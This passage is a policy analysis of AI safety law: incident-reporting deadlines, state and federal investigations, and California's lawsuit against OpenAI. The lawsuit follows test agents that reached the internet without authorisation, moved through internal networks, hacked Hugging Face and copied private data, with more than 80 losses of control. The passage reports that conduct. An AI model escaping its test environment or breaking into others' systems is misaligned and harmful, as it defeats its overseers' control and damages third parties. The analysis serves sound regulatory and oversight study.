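| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably, if the model was large enough |
| SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, unless the deception clause applied |
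| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No, because it was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | Probably not for the main model |

Illinois's SB 315 could not have helped, because the governor signed it in the month of the breach and it does not take effect until 2027.

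The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's because it includes serious property damage even if nobody is hurt. But The Next Web points out that the duty to report starts when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. A model meant only for internal research can apparently stay outside the EU's system altogether, however capable it is.

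However, OpenAI acknowledges that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI had given a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 in late June. If the model was on the European market by the time of the breach, OpenAI might have had to report the model's smaller part in the incident, although someone would still have had to show that the harm was serious.

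Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September, according to Pho, he thought Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

### What an earlier trigger could have changed

A duty to report break-ins would not have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI announced its responsibility one day after making the connection, sooner than either a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline would have required. An earlier trigger would have made more difference. The table shows when reports would have been due if the deadline had run from the day OpenAI's staff first knew of each event.

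| Reportable event | Staff first knew | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in testing reaches the internet without permission | May 31 at the latest | June 3 | June 15 |
| An alert shows models moving around the internal network | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| A model breaks into another company | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |
| Loss of control injures someone | Never | None | None |

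If unauthorised internet access had been reportable, the state would have received a report at least 25 days before the models entered Hugging Face, even under the slower deadline.

It is less clear what the state would have done with an incident report. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review reports and pass them to other agencies, but gives it no power to stop a test. Hugging Face would probably not have received a warning either, because the reports are confidential and the office publishes only anonymised annual summaries. The main benefit might have been inside OpenAI, where a legal deadline for reporting would have given the team that saw the problem in May a reason to tell the company's lawyers. The lawyers would then have asked whether the tests should continue.

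A broad trigger would also produce many reports. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Weil's proposal to punish near misses depends on how often they happen, and more than 80 losses of control without a catastrophe suggest that they may be fairly common. But most of these incidents may have been trivial, and the figure does not show how many could have become catastrophes.

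Early duties based on the model did not prevent the breach either. SB 53 requires safety frameworks to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight, but it sets no security standard for test environments. A stricter law could require developers to stop a test as soon as a model reaches the internet without permission, in which case OpenAI would have had to stop in May. A compute threshold could determine which developers the law covers, but the duty to stop would depend on conduct.

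Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm, which is a further problem for rules based on capability. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and what safeguards they would need before release, and it had reduced safeguards during the tests to get a realistic answer. Legislators who require such tests also need to require a secure place to run them.

### The state and federal investigations

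At the start of August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and that its failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Alabama, which had joined the letter, announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

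Consumer protection law was designed for companies that sell things to the public, and some of the officials described the facts in those terms. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI released an experimental model in July, but the main model escaped from an internal test and no consumer ever used it. An attorney general who relies on these laws has to connect the tests to something OpenAI told its customers or to a danger it created for the public.

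At the end of September, a day before California announced its subpoena, reports appeared that the FTC was likely to expand an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

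California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither law depends on training compute or a count of injuries.

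The state makes two main arguments. The first is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The second is that OpenAI misled the public when it said it ran such tests under strict control and constant monitoring.

The nuisance claim alleges a danger well beyond Hugging Face. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta argued the models threaten "anything connected to the internet" without proper safeguards. The complaint also describes intrusions into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information.

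The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend mostly on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If the court instead counted a misleading statement to each of one million customers, the penalty could reach $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted broadly, as in 2022, when an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based largely on the number of individual communications.

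*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI added that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its objection has some basis. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after the July breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But other developers' failures would not show that OpenAI's tests were safe or its statements accurate.

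The case has barely begun. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only Bonta's comments on it. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI may not answer in court before mid-December. If the case goes to trial, it could last for years. California's public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

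### Whether the older laws were too late

General law reached conduct that the special statute did not, which supports the critics of compute thresholds. But Bonta sued 127 days after the break-in ended, too late to help contain it. By then Hugging Face had removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI had quarantined the main model, delayed some training runs and begun to tighten its test environments.

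The delay came from a lack of information, not from the wording of these laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a court to stop a company that "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so Bonta could in principle have sued in June, but he did not know then that there was anything to sue about. SB 53 was supposed to supply that kind of information, but its main reporting clauses apply only after someone is hurt. The older laws allow action in more situations, but they do not require routine reports that would alert him to those situations.

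Even in November, much of the evidence came from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the count of more than 80 incidents and most of the timeline. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood for their review and limited it to July 7–13. That period excludes the warnings of late May and June 27, which matter most in judging whether the breach was foreseeable. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

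Litigation may eventually produce better evidence, as it did in the Apple case. Internal documents obtained by court order could show who at OpenAI knew about the May warning and why the June test continued.

Supporters of conduct-based law can also reply that a lawsuit is meant to prevent the next incident. Developers now know that California may treat an insecure test as a public nuisance, even if no AI statute covers it. If Bonta wins, the order could set conditions for OpenAI's future tests, and other developers would have good reason to meet them. This is a serious argument, particularly since several companies have had similar incidents.

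OpenAI's own changes are weak evidence for it. The company announced them on August 26, more than three weeks after the attorneys general wrote to it but well before California sued. Fear of legal action may have contributed to the changes, but so may embarrassment or alarm at what the models had done.

The strength of the deterrent also depends on the penalty. Suppose isolating tests properly costs a developer $20 million a year, and the state has an even chance of discovering an unsafe test and winning in court. The developer saves money by taking the risk unless losing would cost it more than $40 million. At $2,500 per violation, a $40 million penalty would require 16,000 violations, or 8,000 for each of two defendants. A court that counted each incident as one violation would never reach that number. An order delaying the developer's next model by a few months could easily cost it more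 than $40 million.

Lawsuits based on voluntary disclosures might also discourage disclosure. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, and the state then used some of those facts against it. Another developer could conclude that publishing less, or looking less closely for escapes, is safer. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem because developers could no longer avoid trouble by staying silent, although they could still fail to look for escapes.

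Deterrence works best when the first incident is small enough to recover from. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and could cancel the stolen credentials within days. If the breach had instead disabled a hospital's computers, the state could have sued under the same laws, but only after patients had been harmed.

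## Who checks compliance and who updates the rules

California learned of the Hugging Face breach because two companies announced it. Most rules for frontier AI similarly rely on information from developers, who calculate their own compute totals, write their own safety frameworks and usually know about an incident first. The laws differ in how far officials can check this information and how quickly anyone can correct an outdated rule.

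### What each rule requires of its enforcer

| Rule | What the enforcer has to establish | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Divestiture | The seller handed over a complete business to a capable buyer | Seller, buyer and any monitor |
| Conduct decree | The firm behaved as ordered for as long as the decree lasted | The firm, its customers and its competitors |
| Revenue threshold | How much the developer earned last year | The developer and its accountants |
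| Compute threshold | How many operations went into a model | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider |
| Duty to follow a safety framework | What the framework promised and what the developer did | The developer and its employees |
| Duty to report incidents | An event happened and met the legal definition | The developer and sometimes a victim |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check because accountants already audit it. A compute threshold seems nearly as easy, since officials have to determine only one number for each model, but they also have to check whether developers above the threshold carry out their duties.

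In antitrust, companies and states harmed by a violation can often go to court themselves. Epic was able to take Apple back to court because the injunction came from Epic's own lawsuit, and 33 states continued against Live Nation after the Justice Department settled. Fewer parties can sue under the AI statutes. In California, only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If an attorney general is too busy or reluctant to act, hardly anyone else can enforce these laws.

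### Who verifies a compute total

SB 53 does not require developers to tell California how much compute they used. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the transparency report for a new frontier model must cover items such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its compute. A developer decides privately whether its model is above the compute threshold and need not tell anyone if it concludes that the model is below it.

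The EU AI Act goes further, because developers must record training compute in technical documentation that the European Commission can demand. But the figure would still come from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

The paper rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. They leave out chips that the developer owns, and no cloud company sees what its customer ran elsewhere. Billing records also count hours, not operations. To convert them, an official would calculate

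operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × rated speed × utilisation

where rated speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually reach.

Suppose the records show 50 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 23,000 chips running for three months. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format and twice as many in an 8-bit one. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 5.4 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the format. The official could not tell whether the model had crossed the American threshold, but would have good reason to question a developer that reported 10^25 FLOP.

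Other tools are less ready. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. A secure meter inside the chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chipmakers started now, regulators could not rely on such meters for at least five and a half years.

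An inspector who could read a developer's training logs would probably assess compliance better and sooner. Such inspections are reasonable under a domestic law, but not under a treaty between countries that refuse each other's inspectors.

### Who reads the frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't require any agency to read them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It must allow only staff with a specific need to see developers' summaries of internal risks. An employee responsible for assessing these risks can take concerns to the attorney general instead.

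The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones. A smaller developer could therefore conceal an incident without risking a penalty under the act.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the idea behind California's law is to trust companies to design their own safety practices while government verifies their claims. So far the law has done more to organise companies' own practices than government verification. The report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

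Illinois gives its officials somewhat more information and funding. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and renew it every year. The agency can divide the cost of administering the law among them. The state will therefore have a list of covered companies and a way to pay for staff, though each company still decides whether it belongs on the list.

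### What Illinois auditors will check

From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to start. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents.

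The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, so the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

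The audit's main weakness is that it checks a developer against its own promises. If a framework promises one superficial test for biological risk and the developer runs it, the auditor should find that the developer complied. A developer that promised ten difficult tests and ran nine would have to explain the missing test in public.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared pollution auditors hired by factories in the usual way with auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked afterwards. The second system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The Illinois rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next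 year still has a reason to be lenient.

Other states are moving more slowly. SB 53 requires no audits, which fits the "light-touch approach" described in the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that in September 2026 California adopted laws setting what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits. But these laws certify auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, and the registry of auditors need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois developers will have to choose their first auditors a year earlier.

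### The EU AI Office's powers since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, interview a developer's representatives and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

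These powers resemble those of Microsoft's technical committee much more closely than anything in California's law does. An official who doubts a safety test can have it repeated instead of relying on a summary. It is unclear whether the office has enough engineers to do this often.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. It would also let the AI Office supervise a company's AI products when the same company developed the underlying model. The proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold, the fines for developers of general-purpose models or the date when enforcement of their duties began.

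### Penalties compared with revenue

All three state laws allow a penalty of up to $1 million for an initial violation. For later violations, New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. The table compares these penalties with the annual revenue of two developers, one at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold and one at $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum per violation | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
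|---|---|---|---|
| California, and first violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Later violations in New York and Illinois | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

The EU's maximum for the larger developer is $600 million, 600 times California's. A fixed sum has less effect as the industry grows, and it has the least effect on the companies with the most capable models.

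California's penalty applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The statute also ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and a court might well award less than the maximum for a missing document. The publicity could hurt a developer more than the penalty, particularly if its customers are banks or government agencies.

### The Midas Project's allegations

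The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, read OpenAI's frameworks closely, which no California agency is required to do. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

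OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

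This defence would matter more for some violations than for others. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it contains no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, much as it would with a disputed clause in Live Nation's decree, but here the company alone wrote the rule. Courts sometimes interpret unclear contract wording against the party that drafted it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, developers would have a reason to write them clearly, although some might respond by promising less.

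The Midas Project's September allegations concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI had published in May. It committed the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

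OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would not fully answer the allegation, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, and their results, when it releases a frontier model. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court found one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing tiers separately.

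In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced at the end of September that the state was also monitoring compliance across the industry. When the state sued OpenAI in November, the complaint's caption cited the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The California Attorney General does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Midas Project made a similar accusation, but the state's case is about the security of OpenAI's tests.

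The OpenAI dispute was about what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises. In the statements that Nolan and Forlini report, OpenAI did not argue that its models fell below the compute threshold. Officials enforcing a law that applies to models above a threshold therefore still have to judge conduct, and the threshold only determines whose conduct they judge.

### How courts change old decrees

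For sixty years, a company that wanted to escape an antitrust decree had to make a "clear showing of grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. This strict test came from *United States v. Swift & Co.*, a 1932 Supreme Court case about meatpackers. The Court relaxed it in 1992 in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*. In that case, a Boston sheriff wanted to put two men in cells that a consent decree reserved for one, because the jail had more inmates than predicted.

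Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to modify a decree must first show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The judge then asks whether the proposed modification is suitably tailored to that change. A party usually cannot rely on a change it expected when it agreed to the decree. Although *Rufo* was about a jail, appeals courts soon applied its approach to antitrust. In 1995 one of them released Kodak from decrees from 1921 and 1954 that restricted how it sold film.

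Courts can also tighten a decree that has not worked. In 1953, a judge refused to break up United Shoe Machinery but imposed conduct rules and called for a review after ten years. The company was still dominant at the review, and in 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could seek stronger relief. United Shoe agreed to a divestiture the following year.

Few people have a reason to revisit a decree that no longer matters. Until 1979, many American antitrust decrees had no end date. In 2018, the Justice Department began reviewing about 1,300 old judgments that were still in force. It looked for decrees whose defendants no longer existed, that only banned what was already illegal, or that no longer suited the market. Judges terminated hundreds of these decrees at the department's request.

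The best-known were the Paramount decrees, which had regulated several film studios since the late 1940s. The decrees made the studios sell their cinemas and barred them from setting minimum ticket prices or forcing cinemas to take films in bundles. By 2019 the studios faced competition from streaming services and from Disney, which the decrees had never covered. The Justice Department asked a court to end the decrees that November, and the judge agreed in August 2020, with a two-year transition for some rules. The court took less than nine months to grant the request, but the department made it about seventy years after the decrees began.

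### How legislators and officials change AI thresholds

The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without a full legislative vote. The Act requires the Commission to use this power when better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary, but sets no formula or timetable.

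California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update them by regulation. The final version is slower, but it keeps the attorney general, who enforces the law, from deciding who can be penalised. If the legislature adopted the recommendations due on January 1, 2027 in an ordinary bill that year, the changes would take effect in January 2028.

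If efficiency improves fivefold each year, as Ball estimates, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of the recommendation would need only 2 × 10^25 a year later. During the EU's objection period, even if it lasted six months, the figure would fall by a little more than half. Both could allow for the delay by setting a lower threshold than they currently need.

| Rule | Who can change it | Main steps |
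|---|---|---|
| American antitrust decree | A judge | A request, evidence of significant change and a suitable modification |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission | Consultation, then three to six months for objections |
| California's compute threshold | The legislature | A yearly recommendation, then a new statute |
| A developer's safety framework | The developer | Publication of the change and its reasons within 30 days |

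The developer's own framework is the easiest of these to change. New York and Illinois have the same 10^26 threshold as California, so changing it while keeping the three laws aligned would require all three legislatures to act.

### Whether a stale threshold is easier to correct

Legally, a threshold is easier to correct than a decree. Legislators and the Commission do not have to prove to a judge that circumstances have changed, and they can tighten the rule as easily as they can relax it. But a company under a burdensome decree knows about the problem and can pay lawyers to fix it, while a developer just below an outdated compute threshold benefits from the mistake and has little reason to report it.

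Companies that a threshold covers unnecessarily are therefore more likely to press for change than companies it misses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that, so the change would have removed most of them from the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Anthropic's request for a lower American threshold is an exception.

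Changing a numerical threshold also cannot correct every kind of error. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold in 2025, although American government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lowering the threshold might cover them, but it would also cover safer models of the same size.

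Delays in updating also matter more for a compute threshold than for an antitrust judgment. Many of the 1,300 old judgments did little harm because their defendants had disappeared. A compute threshold that is two years out of date may miss the models it was meant for. On current estimates, this could happen before California finishes changing its threshold.

Congress avoided some of this problem in merger control by making the HSR filing threshold adjust automatically. Since 2005 it has followed changes in gross national product each year, rising from $50 million to $133.9 million in 2026 without further votes. A compute threshold could fall in a similar way. If T is the original threshold and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold after n years would be

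T / g^n.

Choosing g, the yearly gain in AI efficiency, is difficult because researchers disagree about it, whereas government statisticians publish the national product. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threefold yearly gain would lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, while a fivefold gain would lower it to 8 × 10^23. Legislators could use the slower rate by default and let officials adjust the result each year, so that the threshold would still change if nobody reviewed it.
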